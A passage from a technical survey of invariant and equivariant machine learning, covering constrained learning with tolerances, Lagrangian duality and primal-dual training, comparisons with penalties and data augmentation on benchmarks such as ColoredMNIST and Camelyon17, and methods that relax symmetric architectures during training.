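minimise R(f) subject to E[D(f(X), f(T(X, e)))] ≤ γ for every condition e.

D measures the distance between two predictions, and γ is the tolerance. The left-hand side of the inequality is the violation under condition e, averaged over inputs. For a classifier, f(x) is a list of class probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists p and q, this is the sum of p_k·ln(p_k/q_k) over the classes k. It is zero if the lists are identical and positive otherwise.

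Setting γ = 0 recovers the exact problem, because a nonnegative quantity can average zero only if it is zero almost everywhere. When γ > 0, some predictors have a violation strictly below the limit γ. For example, a predictor that always gives the same output has zero violation. When γ = 0, no predictor can be strictly below the limit, because a violation cannot be negative.

In the two-weight example, swapping the inputs changes the output by 2d(x1 − x2), where d is half the difference between the weights. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the mean square of x1 − x2 is 2, so the mean squared violation is 8d². The condition 8d² ≤ γ allows a strip of weights around the line w1 = w2 instead of only the line. For γ = 0.02, d can take any value from −0.05 to 0.05.

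### Turning the constraint into a price

The standard way to solve such a problem begins with the Lagrangian, which combines the risk and the constraints in one expression:

Λ(f, λ) = R(f) + sum over e of λ(e)·(violation under e − γ).

Each multiplier λ(e) is a non-negative number that sets the penalty per unit of violation above the tolerance. With infinitely many conditions, an integral replaces the sum.

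Suppose an opponent sees f and then picks the multipliers that make Λ as large as possible. If f exceeds the tolerance under some condition, the opponent can make Λ arbitrarily large by raising that condition's multiplier. If f is within every tolerance, the largest value the opponent can reach is R(f), by setting all the multipliers to zero. Minimising over f against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the relaxed problem.

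The dual problem reverses the order of play. The opponent chooses the multipliers first, and the learner then minimises Λ over f, which is an ordinary unconstrained training problem. The dual value is the largest minimum the opponent can force. Since moving second helps the learner, the dual value never exceeds the true constrained minimum. The difference between them is the duality gap.

The cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues, which minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, has a large gap. The best allowed angle is 30 degrees, where the loss is 0.866. For a fixed λ, the minimum of the Lagrangian cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5) is the smaller of 1 − 0.5λ (at 0 degrees) and 0.5λ (at 90 degrees). The opponent's best choice is λ = 1, which makes both values 0.5. The gap is therefore 0.866 − 0.5 = 0.366.

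A convex problem has no gap if some candidate satisfies every constraint with strict inequality. The relaxed invariance problem is convex if f can be any function and both ℓ and D are convex, because averaging two predictors then gives a risk no higher than their average risk and a violation no larger than their average violation. The problem becomes non-convex only when we optimize over a network's weights. But a large network can approximate almost any function, so the gap should be small.

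*The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a bound, which Robey and colleagues extended to infinitely many constraints. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), Chamon, Paternain and colleagues dropped the requirement that the losses be convex. The key step is to combine two predictors by applying one in some region of the input space and the other elsewhere. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) uses the same step. If inputs vary continuously, the achievable combinations of loss and constraint values then form a convex set. This works when each constraint depends on one input at a time. An invariance constraint compares two inputs, which may fall in different regions, so the proof of Robey and colleagues relies on the convexity of ℓ and D instead.

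### The primal-dual algorithm

Robey and colleagues solve the dual problem approximately by updating the weights and the multiplier in turn. For each small batch of training images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Use the learned transformation model to generate a copy x̃_j of each image x_j under a randomly drawn condition.
2. Compute the violation v, the mean of D(f(x_j), f(x̃_j)) over the batch.
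3. Compute the ordinary loss on the batch.
4. Move the network's weights one gradient step in the direction that lowers loss + λv.
5. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + step·(v − γ)).

These steps repeat until training converges. A penalty method would end each round at step 4 and keep λ fixed. In this method, λ rises while the violation exceeds the tolerance and falls while it is below. Three classifiers were trained on ColoredMNIST with γ = 0.025, and each was tested on a different condition. For two of them, the violation dropped below the tolerance early and λ decayed to zero. For the third, λ kept growing until the violation came down to about 0.025.

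In the two-weight example, suppose the learner fully minimises 2(d − 0.3)² + 8λd² before each update of λ, which gives d = 0.3/(1 + 4λ). Training starts with λ = 0 and d = 0.3, so the violation is 0.72. With γ = 0.02 and a step of 1, λ rises to 0.70, then 0.73, then 0.76. It approaches 1.25, where d = 0.05 and the violation equals γ.

The theory covers a version that has a separate multiplier for each training condition and almost fully minimises the Lagrangian before updating the multipliers. The practical version takes one gradient step at a time and uses a single multiplier. Using a single multiplier weakens the constraint, because v is then an average over random conditions as well as over images. A small violation under common staining styles can offset a large one under a rare style.

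The dual problem printed in the main text of the paper matches neither version. It restricts λ to probability distributions over the conditions, so the multipliers must add up to 1. In the convex case, this amounts to minimising

R(f) + (the largest violation under any condition) − γ,

which is a penalty method with the weight fixed at 1. The tolerance then has no effect on the solution. In the two-weight example, the result is d = 0.06 for every γ. The violation is 0.0288, which is too large if γ = 0.02 and needlessly small if γ = 0.08.

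The restricted dual also violates the paper's bound, which requires the dual value to be at least the constrained minimum when the learner uses a limited class of networks. For γ = 0.02, the restricted dual value is 0.124 and the constrained minimum is 0.125, both without the constant part of the loss. The proof in the appendix, the algorithm and the dual problem for finite samples all allow any non-negative multipliers. The restriction therefore appears to be a mistake, and the guarantee applies to the unrestricted version.

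### Three sources of error

The main theorem of Robey and colleagues compares two numbers. One is P*, the lowest risk of any exactly invariant predictor. The other is the dual value for a network of limited size and N training examples. With high probability, they differ by at most

Lγ + kε(1 + ‖λ‖) + (a term of order √(log N / N)).

The tolerance error, Lγ, comes from solving the relaxed problem instead of the exact one. The constant L limits how fast the minimum risk can fall as the tolerance grows. The theorem assumes that a finite L exists, which the paper acknowledges is not guaranteed in general.

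The approximation error, kε(1 + ‖λ‖), reflects the limits of the network. For every function in the ideal class, some choice of weights must match it to within ε on average. The constant k measures how sensitive ℓ and D are to changes in the predictions, and ‖λ‖ is the total of the best multipliers for a slightly stricter tolerance, γ − kε. This part assumes that ℓ and D are convex and that some predictor has a violation below the stricter tolerance. A constant predictor meets the second condition if γ is greater than kε. The theorem therefore does not cover smaller tolerances, including training directly with γ = 0.

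The sampling error, of order √(log N / N), assumes N independent examples of the underlying input X. Nobody observes X in practice, so Robey and colleagues use the hospitals' own images instead. The theorem also assumes that ℓ and D are bounded and that the class of networks has a finite VC dimension, which limits its ability to fit arbitrary labellings. The KL divergence grows without limit as q's probability for a label approaches zero while p's stays positive, so the theorem covers it only if the network's probabilities stay above some fixed positive number.

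The bound needs a term for conditions missing from the training data, but it has none. In the earlier task of deciding whether a number is above 50, one instrument is accurate, the other reads 1 too high, and every exactly invariant predictor is wrong half the time. If all the training data come from the accurate instrument, the constraint has no effect, and a flexible predictor can reach zero error. The two numbers in the theorem then differ by 0.5, and more data from the same instrument does not reduce the difference. The guarantee makes sense only if the training conditions represent the others well.

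### The tolerance error can be infinite per unit of tolerance

Suppose that the best weights in the two-weight example really are (1.3, 0.7), so the risk is 2(s − 1)² + 2(d − 0.3)² plus a constant. With a tolerance γ below 0.72, the best allowed d is at the edge of the strip, at √(γ/8). The constraint then adds

2(0.3 − √(γ/8))²

to the risk. The best multiplier is (0.3 − d)/(4d).

| Tolerance γ | Best d | Added risk | Multiplier | Risk saved per unit of γ |
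|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.174 | 14.75 | 29.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | no finite value | – |

The last column shows how much the tolerance lowers the risk compared with exact invariance, divided by γ. L must be at least as large as every number in that column, but these numbers grow without limit as γ falls to zero, so no finite L exists and the bound gives no guarantee here. The relaxed solution still approaches the exact one, but the error shrinks like √γ instead of γ, so making the error ten times smaller takes a tolerance about a hundred times smaller.

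Barthakur and Chamon describe multipliers as sensitivities. In a convex problem with a smooth minimum, the multiplier λ is the rate at which the minimum risk falls as the tolerance γ grows. At γ = 0.02, for example, raising the tolerance by 0.001 lowers the risk by about 0.00125. Cutting γ from 0.02 to 0.0002 multiplies λ by almost 12. This makes the approximation error larger, since multipliers appear in it. Training also takes longer, because the number of rounds in the convergence theorem of Robey and colleagues grows in proportion to the best multipliers.

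The flat bottom of 8d² causes this, and it also explains why a smooth penalty never quite reaches zero. Barthakur and Chamon warn that, in general, rewriting an equation as "its square is at most zero" allows the same solutions but invalidates the existing duality guarantees. They also warn that allowing a very small tolerance instead can make even a convex problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes have very large effects.

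Distance measures with a kink at zero avoid the problem in this example. The mean absolute change in the output is about 2.26|d|, so the constraint adds 2(0.3 − γ/2.26)² to the risk, and L is 0.53. The square root of the mean squared change, 2.83|d|, gives an L of 0.42. For class probabilities, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is a natural choice.

The KL divergence used in practice has no kink and is approximately quadratic for small changes. Near a predicted probability of 50%, it is about 8d², where d is half the change in probability. Moving from 50% to 60% gives a divergence of about 0.02. Moving from 50% to 51%, a tenth as far, gives about 0.0002, which is a hundred times smaller.

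Even when L is finite, it can be large. In the instrument example, suppose the predictor answers "yes" with some probability, and the violation is the average change in that probability from one instrument to the other. With tolerance γ, the lowest error rate on the accurate instrument is 0.5 − 50γ, so L = 50. A tolerance of 0.01 is enough to allow the rule "yes if the reading is above 50", which is almost always right, so the relaxed solution is far from the exact one and much more useful.

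At the other extreme, if the best weights in the two-weight example were already equal, the constraint would not increase the risk and L would be zero. The tolerance error matters only when the best unconstrained predictor is not already invariant.

An alternative is to keep the equation and allow its multiplier to be negative. Barthakur and Chamon extended the duality theory to this case. For the equation w1 − w2 = 0, the best multiplier is finite, at 0.6. But the theory requires a constraint quantity that can be slightly negative or slightly positive, which rules out the usual measures of violation. The average signed change, E[f(X) − f(gX)], can take both signs in general, but it does not measure invariance. In the two-weight example it is zero for every d, because increases and decreases cancel.

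Fairness constraints often fit the theory better. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict who will reoffend, Barthakur and Chamon required each group to have the same rate of positive predictions as the whole population. A tolerance of 0.0001 gave nearly the same differences between groups and the same multipliers as the exact equation. A tolerance of 0.01 changed both noticeably.

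### A small average can hide large violations

An average violation of 0.025 still allows large violations on some inputs. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.025/0.5, or 5%, of inputs can have a violation of 0.5 or more, and the share can be that high if the violation is zero everywhere else. For example, if the predicted probability of cancer falls from 50% to 10% when the staining changes, the KL divergence is 0.51. This could happen to almost 5% of the images without breaking the constraint. The constraint would also allow the prediction for every image to shift from 50% to about 61%.

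The measured violation also depends on whether the worst transformation is chosen before or after averaging over images. Suppose ten staining styles each change the classifier's answer on a different 2% of images. The violation under each style is only 2%, but 20% of the images get a different answer under at least one style. The loss-based measure of Hounie and colleagues takes the worst transformation for each input before averaging, so it would include all of these images if the changes affected the loss. It still averages over the data so that unusual inputs count for less.

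To rule out large violations on rare inputs, the limit has to apply to each input separately, so that small violations on some inputs can't offset a large one on another. Each input then needs its own multiplier. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) deals with such pointwise constraints.

### Does the final network satisfy the constraint?

A small duality gap means that the optimal primal and dual values are close, but the trained network may still violate the tolerance. In the cosine example with λ = 1, the angles 0 and 90 degrees both minimise the Lagrangian, and both give exactly the dual value of 0.5. But sin x is 0 at 0 degrees, which is stricter than necessary, and 1 at 90 degrees, which is twice the limit.

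The multiplier update does not resolve this. At 90 degrees the constraint fails, so λ rises above 1 and the minimum jumps to 0 degrees. There the constraint holds easily, so λ falls below 1 and the minimum jumps back to 90 degrees. Only the average over many rounds meets the limit.

One remedy is to make each prediction with a network chosen at random from all the rounds. Hounie and colleagues note that this gives stronger guarantees but requires storing the weights from every round. It can also violate invariance, because two versions of the same input may go to different networks and get different answers.

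Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, studied how serious the problem is for a single network. They also used COMPAS and required the predictions to stay nearly the same, in average KL divergence, when someone changes the recorded gender or race. After accuracy had settled, at least one constraint failed in 85% of the training iterations shown, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would usually produce a network that breaks some constraint. Each constraint but one failed in 30% to 45% of the iterations.

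The violations may still be small. Elenter and colleagues proved that when the multipliers are optimal, any network that minimises the Lagrangian has nearly the same constraint values as the ideal function. The difference is at most

C·√(ε(1 + ‖λ‖)),

where ε again measures how closely the network can match any function in the ideal class. A richer network therefore makes the constraint easier to satisfy, as well as fitting the data better. To halve the bound, ε must be four times smaller.

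The proof requires a strongly convex objective, such as squared error, so that each choice of multipliers has only one best function. This rules out the jumping between two solutions in the cosine example, at least for the ideal functions that the network approximates. The proof also requires smooth, convex constraints, a function that satisfies them by some margin, and constraint values that respond independently to small changes in the function. The theorem does not account for the error from using a finite sample.

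The experiments agreed with the theorem. The last network and a random choice among the stored networks had similar accuracy and violations. Increasing the network's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

For invariance, this guarantee is weakest when the tolerance is close to zero. The multipliers can grow without limit, as in the two-weight example. The factor C also grows, because it depends on how steeply the constraint changes at the solution, and the slope of 8d² is 16d, which approaches zero as d does.

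*AL-CoLe* (2025) uses another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual multiplier term to reduce the duality gap. In the cosine example, the expression

cos x + 0.577(sin x − 0.5) + 2.5(sin x − 0.5)²

is smallest at exactly 30 degrees, where it equals 0.866. At 0 and 90 degrees it is 1.34 and 0.91, so the minimum no longer jumps between the two ends. The penalty weight can stay finite because the multiplier, 0.577, balances the pull of the loss at the solution.

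## Do penalties and data augmentation achieve what a constraint achieves?

Most people who want an invariant network add a fixed-weight penalty to the loss or use data augmentation, keeping the label of each transformed copy unchanged. Fewer use an exact construction or a tolerance. Penalties and augmentation are closely related to each other and to primal-dual training, but neither sets a limit on the violation that the trained network must meet.

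### When augmentation amounts to a penalty

In 1994, Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, worked out the relation for squared error. If t is the correct output, the error on a transformed copy is

t − f(gx) = (t − f(x)) − (f(gx) − f(x)).

Squaring this and averaging over examples and transformations gives

augmented loss = E[(t − f(x))²] + E[(f(gx) − f(x))²] − 2E[(t − f(x))(f(gx) − f(x))].

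The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the violation. The third measures how far the errors on the data correlate with the changes in the output. Without the third term, training on transformed copies would be the same as adding a penalty on output changes. How often and how strongly the copies are transformed would determine the weight of that penalty, so the user would not choose it separately.

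The correlation term is zero if f is already invariant. It is also zero if f(x) is the average correct output for each x, because the errors at each x then cancel. Similarly, if a network is flexible enough to fit every training example exactly, all the weights that do so have zero error on the original data, so augmentation favours those whose outputs change least under the transformations.

The two-weight example shows why the correlation term matters. Suppose augmentation swaps the inputs of each example with probability ½. The ordinary loss is 2(d − 0.3)² plus a constant, the violation term is 4d², and the correlation term is 4d(0.3 − d). Their sum is 2d² plus a constant, as found earlier for the loss averaged over the whole group, so the best d is zero. Adding only the penalty 4d² to the ordinary loss gives a best d of 0.1. The correlation term is zero at d = 0, but its slope there is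 1.2, which cancels the ordinary loss's slope of −1.2.

For small transformations, the penalty has a simple form. Suppose augmentation rotates images by random angles with mean zero and variance σ². The output changes by roughly the angle times the slope ∂f/∂θ, so the violation is about σ²E[(∂f/∂θ)²]. Leen showed that, to this order of accuracy, the correlation term does not affect the solution if the network can represent the best predictor. That leaves only the violation, which is the tangent prop penalty Simard and colleagues proposed in 1992, here with weight σ².

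That penalty weight is usually small. Rotations with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, or 0.087 radians, give a penalty weight of about 0.0076. A penalty weight of 1 would require a standard deviation of 57 degrees, and the approximation fails long before that. Leen also warned that the equivalence applies only to the model's best weights, which training may reach at different speeds with the two methods.

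### A penalty is a multiplier that never moves

If λ stays fixed in primal-dual training, the tolerance γ only adds a constant to the objective, so γ has no effect and the method reduces to a penalty. Robey and colleagues add that standard learning theory then guarantees only that the sum of loss and penalty carries over to new data, with no separate guarantee for the constraint violation.

In a convex problem like the two-weight example, some fixed λ gives the constrained solution, but finding it is difficult. With a violation of 8d² and a tolerance of 0.02, the right λ was 1.25 for an unconstrained fit of d = 0.3. If the true relation is symmetric and the 0.3 comes from noise in a small sample, four times as much data would typically halve d to 0.15, and the right λ would be 0.5. With 36 times as much data, d would be about 0.05, which meets the tolerance without any penalty. Keeping λ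 = 1.25 after the fourfold increase would give d = 0.025 and a violation of 0.005, a quarter of the tolerance.

Hounie and colleagues argue more generally that the amount of invariance required should depend only on the task, whereas the λ that achieves it also depends on the sample size, the model and the training algorithm. For example, gradient descent that starts at d = 0 and stops early can stay within the tolerance with λ = 0.

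### The 2021 comparison on coloured digits

Robey and colleagues compared the methods on ColoredMNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does. The colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the condition. They trained each classifier on two conditions and tested it on the remaining one. A classifier that relies on colour scores about 10% when tested on the 10% condition, because the colours there are reversed. The best possible average across the three tests is 75%.

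The learned transformation model could turn a red 5 into a green 5, so requiring the same prediction for both stops the predictor from using colour. But this dataset violates the method's assumptions, so the guarantees do not apply to these results. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training method | Colour agrees 90% | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
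| Ordinary training | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| Augmentation through the transformation model | 72.0 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 48.3 |
| Fixed penalty, with augmentation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 27.2 | 58.1 |
| Adjusted multiplier, with augmentation | 72.7 | 71.4 | 33.2 | 59.0 |
| Adjusted multiplier, without augmentation | 73.7 | 68.4 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

Robey and colleagues credit the adjusted multiplier with raising average accuracy from 58.1%, under a fixed penalty, to 68.5%. However, the fixed-penalty classifiers also trained on transformed copies, and the classifiers that averaged 68.5% did not. When both use augmentation, adjusting the multiplier adds only 0.9 points. They did not test a fixed penalty without augmentation, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Augmentation also lowers accuracy in the reversed condition from 63.5% to 33.2%, which is an oddly large drop.

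The fixed penalty did leave a larger violation. In one of its three runs, the violation never fell to 0.025, the tolerance that the primal-dual runs used. But the search for a good penalty weight only covered values from 0.5 to 10, and a larger weight might have met the tolerance.

The 36.7% baseline depends on how one chooses among trained models. Robey and colleagues used cross-validation that holds out one training condition at a time. *Moment Alignment* (2025) instead chose models by their accuracy on spare data from the training conditions. Ordinary training then scored 72.2%, 72.9% and 10.1% in the three conditions, and its average of 51.7% was higher than augmentation's in the 2021 table. Three more elaborate methods averaged between 51.4% and 52.2% and also scored about 10% in the reversed condition. The 63.5% that Robey and colleagues reached in that condition is therefore still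 striking, but much of their 32-point average gain came from a weak baseline.

### Tissue slides and the choice of transformation

The largest gain on realistic data was on Camelyon17, a set of about 400,000 small tissue images from several hospitals. Primal-dual training with a learned transformation model reached 94.8% at an unseen hospital, compared with 73.3% for ordinary training, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.4 points instead of 9.9. On FMoW, which has about 500,000 aerial images labelled by land use, the gain was only one point, from 51.3% to 52.3%.

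Robey and colleagues attribute the Camelyon17 result to the learned model's ability to vary colour and brightness. To test this, they kept the constraint and replaced the learned model with hand-picked transformations: changes in brightness and contrast, random changes in colour, and three versions of RandAugment, which applies random edits from a list. The hand-picked transformations also did well, though the learned model did best. Robey and colleagues did not report Camelyon17 results for the transformations without the constraint.

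In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) randomly varied the colours of the two dyes that pathologists use and trained on the altered images in the ordinary way. This reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the best of the more general methods they tested. They argue that an augmentation should randomise only what is irrelevant to the label, such as the differences in dye between hospitals. Hospitals also differ in how advanced their patients' cancers are, which shows in the tissue and helps with the diagnosis. Augmentations that try to erase every difference between hospitals can distort the cells and lose that information.

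*Self-supervised Vision Transformer are Scalable Generative Models for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists results for several methods with the same type of classifier. At the test hospital, ordinary training scored 70.8%, varying the dye colours scored 92.1%, and the constrained method of Robey and colleagues scored 93.3%. Two other augmentation methods scored higher, ContriMix with 94.6% and the paper's own method with 95.4%. The paper's method adds synthetic images that combine the tissue of one image with the look of another. At a second unseen hospital, used for validation, varying the dye colours scored 92.7%, compared with 88.1% for the constrained method.

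In *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) trained on data from four hospitals and tested on a fifth. Simple augmentation with random colour changes raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, from 0.63 to 0.94. Four methods that encourage features shared between hospitals, without a transformation model, scored between 0.71 and 0.82. These numbers are not directly comparable with those from the 2021 experiments, which used fewer training hospitals. But most of the gain on Camelyon17 seems to come from choosing the right transformation, and plain augmentation is enough to obtain it. None of these later comparisons tests the same transformation with and without a constraint, so they don't show whether the constraint adds anything. They also measure accuracy, which can be high even when the violation is large.

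Doerrich and colleagues also cast doubt on the advantage of learned transformations. They gave each image the colours of another by adjusting every pixel value x in each colour channel:

x′ = (x − mean of this image) × (spread of the other / spread of this image) + mean of the other.

This formula changes colours without moving anything, so it cannot add or remove a cell. On a standard measure of preserved structure, where 1 means an unchanged image, it scored 0.84, while 13 neural networks that restyle images scored between 0.42 and 0.83. Used as an augmentation, it scored 0.93 on Camelyon17 and 0.87 on a harder test with a different staining technique, where random colour changes scored 0.71. The comparison did not include the model that Robey and colleagues used, and no classifiers were trained on the neural networks' images.

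For rotations and similar transformations, labels can help a model learn which ones leave the correct answer unchanged. *LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) learns a few matrices L_i and produces each transformation as the matrix exponential of w1·L1 + w2·L2 + …, where the w_i are random numbers. For example, a single matrix L1 with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) gives a rotation by the angle w1. The training objective adds the loss on transformed inputs, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the ordinary loss. A transformation that changes the correct answer raises the loss, so training moves the matrices away from it. The identity never changes the answer, so another term penalizes transformations that leave the input almost unchanged.

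Santos-Escriche and colleagues proved that if the labels contain no noise and the network can represent the true relation, then every transformation learned at the best solution is a true symmetry. But some symmetries may not be learned, and reflections never are, because they cannot be reached continuously from the identity.

### Letting the constraint set the amount of augmentation

Hounie and colleagues combine augmentation with their constraint, the limit ε on the average worst-case loss over transformed inputs. The first step is to rewrite the worst case as an average:

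max over g of ℓ(f(gx), y) = max over p of (the mean of ℓ(f(gx), y) when g is drawn from p),

where p ranges over all probability distributions on the transformations. The two sides are equal because the best p puts all its weight on the worst transformations. The constraint therefore defines its own augmentation, which differs between examples and changes as the network learns.

Finding the worst transformation of an image is difficult even when the choice is only between angles and shifts, because a deep network's loss varies irregularly. Hounie and colleagues therefore settle for a smoother distribution, in which the probability of each transformation is proportional to its loss. They sample from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

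1. Draw a transformation g at random and compute the loss on gx.
2. Draw another transformation g′ and compute the loss on g′x.
3. Replace g by g′ with probability min(1, loss on g′x / loss on gx), and otherwise keep g.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If two transformations have losses of 0.5 and 2.0, the algorithm always accepts a move from the first to the second but accepts the reverse move only a quarter of the time. In the long run, it samples the second four times as often as the first. The algorithm needs only the values of the loss, so the transformations don't have to be differentiable or form a group. In the main experiments it made only two repetitions, so it favoured harmful transformations only mildly.

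The multiplier λ then sets the amount of augmentation. Minimising the loss on the originals plus λ times the loss on the copies is equivalent to transforming a share λ/(1 + λ) of the training examples, which is none for λ = 0, half for λ = 1 and three quarters for λ = 3. Primal-dual updates adjust λ during training. For most limits, λ grew until the network met the constraint and then shrank towards the end of training. For the strictest limits, λ had not settled after 200 passes through the data.

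The constrained method made modest gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. With the smaller of two networks, TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen transformation to each image, reached 96.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.86% on CIFAR-100. The constrained method reached 97.05% and 81.19%. With the larger network, it gained 0.4 and 0.6 points. These figures are for a wide range of transformation strengths. With a narrower range, the constrained method scored 83.53% on CIFAR-100 with the larger network, slightly below the 84.02% of an earlier method. On photographs of house numbers, it was 0.1 points better with the narrow range and 0.1 points worse with the wide one.

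The method still requires tuning, because someone has to choose ε. Hounie and colleagues chose it by cross-validation for the smaller network, then adjusted it in other settings until λ ended small but positive. But training with many values of ε worked better than training without augmentation, and the final λ indicates whether the constraint had any effect. λ was almost zero once ε exceeded about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100.

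The sampling frequencies show which transformations are difficult, which a single multiplier can't do because it covers all of them together. Geometric transformations such as shears and rotations were sampled more often than colour changes, and most transformations were sampled most often at their extreme strengths. The gap between geometric and colour changes was wider on house numbers than on CIFAR, which makes sense because digits are recognisable by shape in any colour. But a high frequency only means a high loss, which may arise because the network hasn't learned the invariance yet or because the transformation has made the image unrecognisable.

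### Averaging many augmented networks

A single network trained on transformed copies is usually only approximately invariant, but the average prediction of infinitely many such networks can be exactly invariant. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) builds on recent theorems to this effect, which concern the mean prediction over all random starting weights when every network trains on fully augmented data.

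The reason is a symmetry between training runs. In many architectures, transforming the input has the same effect on the output as rearranging the weights. In the two-weight predictor, for example, swapping the inputs has the same effect as swapping w1 and w2. The fully augmented loss does not change when the weights are rearranged, so if one run starts from a rearranged version of another's weights, it follows a rearranged version of the same path. If both starting points are equally likely, so are both end points. A network that ends with weights (1.02, 0.98) is then as likely as one that ends with (0.98, 1.02). These two networks predict 4.04 and 3.96 on the input (3, 1), and 3.96 and 4.04 on (1, 3), so their mean prediction is 4 on both inputs.

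This argument holds for any input and at any point in training, so the mean prediction is invariant even for inputs unlike the training data and for half-trained networks. It requires the augmentation to cover the whole group evenly and the architecture to allow the rearrangement. For example, a quarter turn maps a 3 × 3 image filter to another 3 × 3 filter, but it maps a 1 × 3 filter to a 3 × 1 filter, which the network may not contain.

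A finite ensemble is only approximately invariant. Each network's prediction is an invariant part plus a remainder h, and the remainders average to zero over all possible networks. Averaging M independent networks divides the mean of h² by M. Ten networks therefore reduce the typical change in the output when the input is transformed to about 32% of its original size, and reducing it to 1% takes 10,000 networks. Averaging one network's predictions over M random transformations reduces this change just as much without extra training, so an ensemble is a poor choice if invariance is the only aim.

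Huang and colleagues study stochastic weight averaging, a substitute that takes less compute. It averages the weights at several points near the end of one training run into a single network, so neither training nor prediction has to be repeated. Near a minimum, the random choice of training examples keeps pushing the weights away while the gradient pulls them back. Huang and colleagues model this as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard description of random motion with a steady pull towards a centre. If the centre is symmetric, as with d = 0 in the two-weight example, the deviations on either side partly cancel in the average.

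Successive weights resemble each other, so averaging them cancels their deviations more slowly than averaging independent networks would. If each step keeps 90% of the previous deviation and adds fresh noise, averaging 1,900 steps reduces the deviation about as much as averaging 100 independent values.

Huang and colleagues derived a bound, in the limit of infinitely wide networks, showing that weight averaging reduces the non-equivariant part of the loss by more than its general effect on performance would explain. The bound assumes a finite group and a well-trained network. They also observed the improvement with seven types of model on five image datasets, and on a molecular task with 3D rotations. The averaged network is still only approximately invariant. Unlike an ensemble, it comes from a single starting point, so if training settles around asymmetric weights, averaging does not remove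 the asymmetry.

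## Can a network be loosened during training and still end up exactly invariant?

Layers with built-in symmetry satisfy it exactly for any weights, but they can be hard to train, even on data with exactly that symmetry. Several methods therefore loosen the layers during training by adding unconstrained branches, then delete the branches at the end. The finished network is exactly symmetric however training went, though its accuracy varies.

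### How a symmetric architecture can trap training

A network with two shared weights is enough to show the problem. It has three inputs and three hidden ReLU neurons, and it adds up the neurons' outputs. To make the sum invariant to reordering, each neuron gives weight p to one input and weight q to the other two:

f(x) = ReLU(p·x1 + q·x2 + q·x3) + ReLU(q·x1 + p·x2 + q·x3) + ReLU(q·x1 + q·x2 + p·x3).

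Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the correct answer is ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x3). The weights p = 1 and q = 0 fit perfectly, but the error has a second minimum at about p = −0.31 and q = 0.66. The mean squared error there is 0.048, or about 5% of the variance of the correct answer. The line p = q separates the two minima, and the error on it is never below 0.48. Gradient descent with small steps doesn't increase the error, so once the error falls below 0.48 on the second minimum's side, training cannot cross the line to reach the perfect fit.

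Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, trace such traps to a symmetry of the weights. Reordering the hidden neurons of an ordinary network never changes its output. When p = q, the three neurons are identical, so they receive identical gradients and stay identical, which makes the line p = q a barrier. Such a barrier is harmless in an ordinary network, because reordering the neurons turns the weights on one side into weights on the other that compute the same function. With shared weights, swapping only the first two neurons would break the pattern of p's and q's, so the two sides contain different functions and the perfect fit may be on only one of them.

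They proved that, under some technical conditions, a second minimum must exist if the barrier has exactly one dimension fewer than the space of allowed weights. This requirement fails if the network reads two lists of three numbers instead of one. The network then has weights p1, q1, p2 and q2, and the neurons are identical only when p1 = q1 and p2 = q2, so the barrier has two dimensions fewer than the space and training can go around it. The requirement is strong because most practical networks have many such channels. The analysis also covers only networks in which G permutes the hidden values.

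Xie and Smidt tested the idea by training small networks to copy a "teacher" network of the same architecture, so a perfect fit always existed. Training reached that fit only from starting weights on one side of the barrier. They then took a network stuck at the bad minimum, removed the constraint and continued training. The loss kept falling while the violation rose and then returned to zero. The final weights were the teacher's, but with the hidden neurons in a different order. The network was exactly symmetric again, but G now permuted its hidden neurons differently. A method that deletes the added branches at the end returns the network to the original arrangement, so it could not have kept this solution. It would have to reach the side of the barrier in the original space that leads to the perfect fit.

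Once Xie and Smidt removed the constraint, their bad minimum became a saddle point, where the loss decreases in some direction. Nordenfors and colleagues had described this kind of instability, but Xie and Smidt do not yet know when it happens in general.

### Adding a branch and taking it away

In the loosened network, layer i computes an equivariant part plus a_i times an unconstrained part. Setting every a_i to zero removes the unconstrained parts and leaves the original architecture, with its original number of weights. But this also discards whatever those parts have learned. If an unconstrained part's output is large when it is removed, later layers receive inputs they were not trained on.

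Pertigkiozoglou, Chatzipantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, set the coefficients by hand. In every layer, the coefficient rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the first half of training and falls back to 0 during the second half. Two penalties keep the branches from becoming indispensable. One is on the size of each branch's output. The other measures how far the branch is from being equivariant, using the quantity

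W·A_in − A_out·W,

where W is the branch's weight matrix, and A_in and A_out describe an infinitesimal transformation of its input and output. For rotations in three dimensions, it is enough to check one infinitesimal rotation around each axis.

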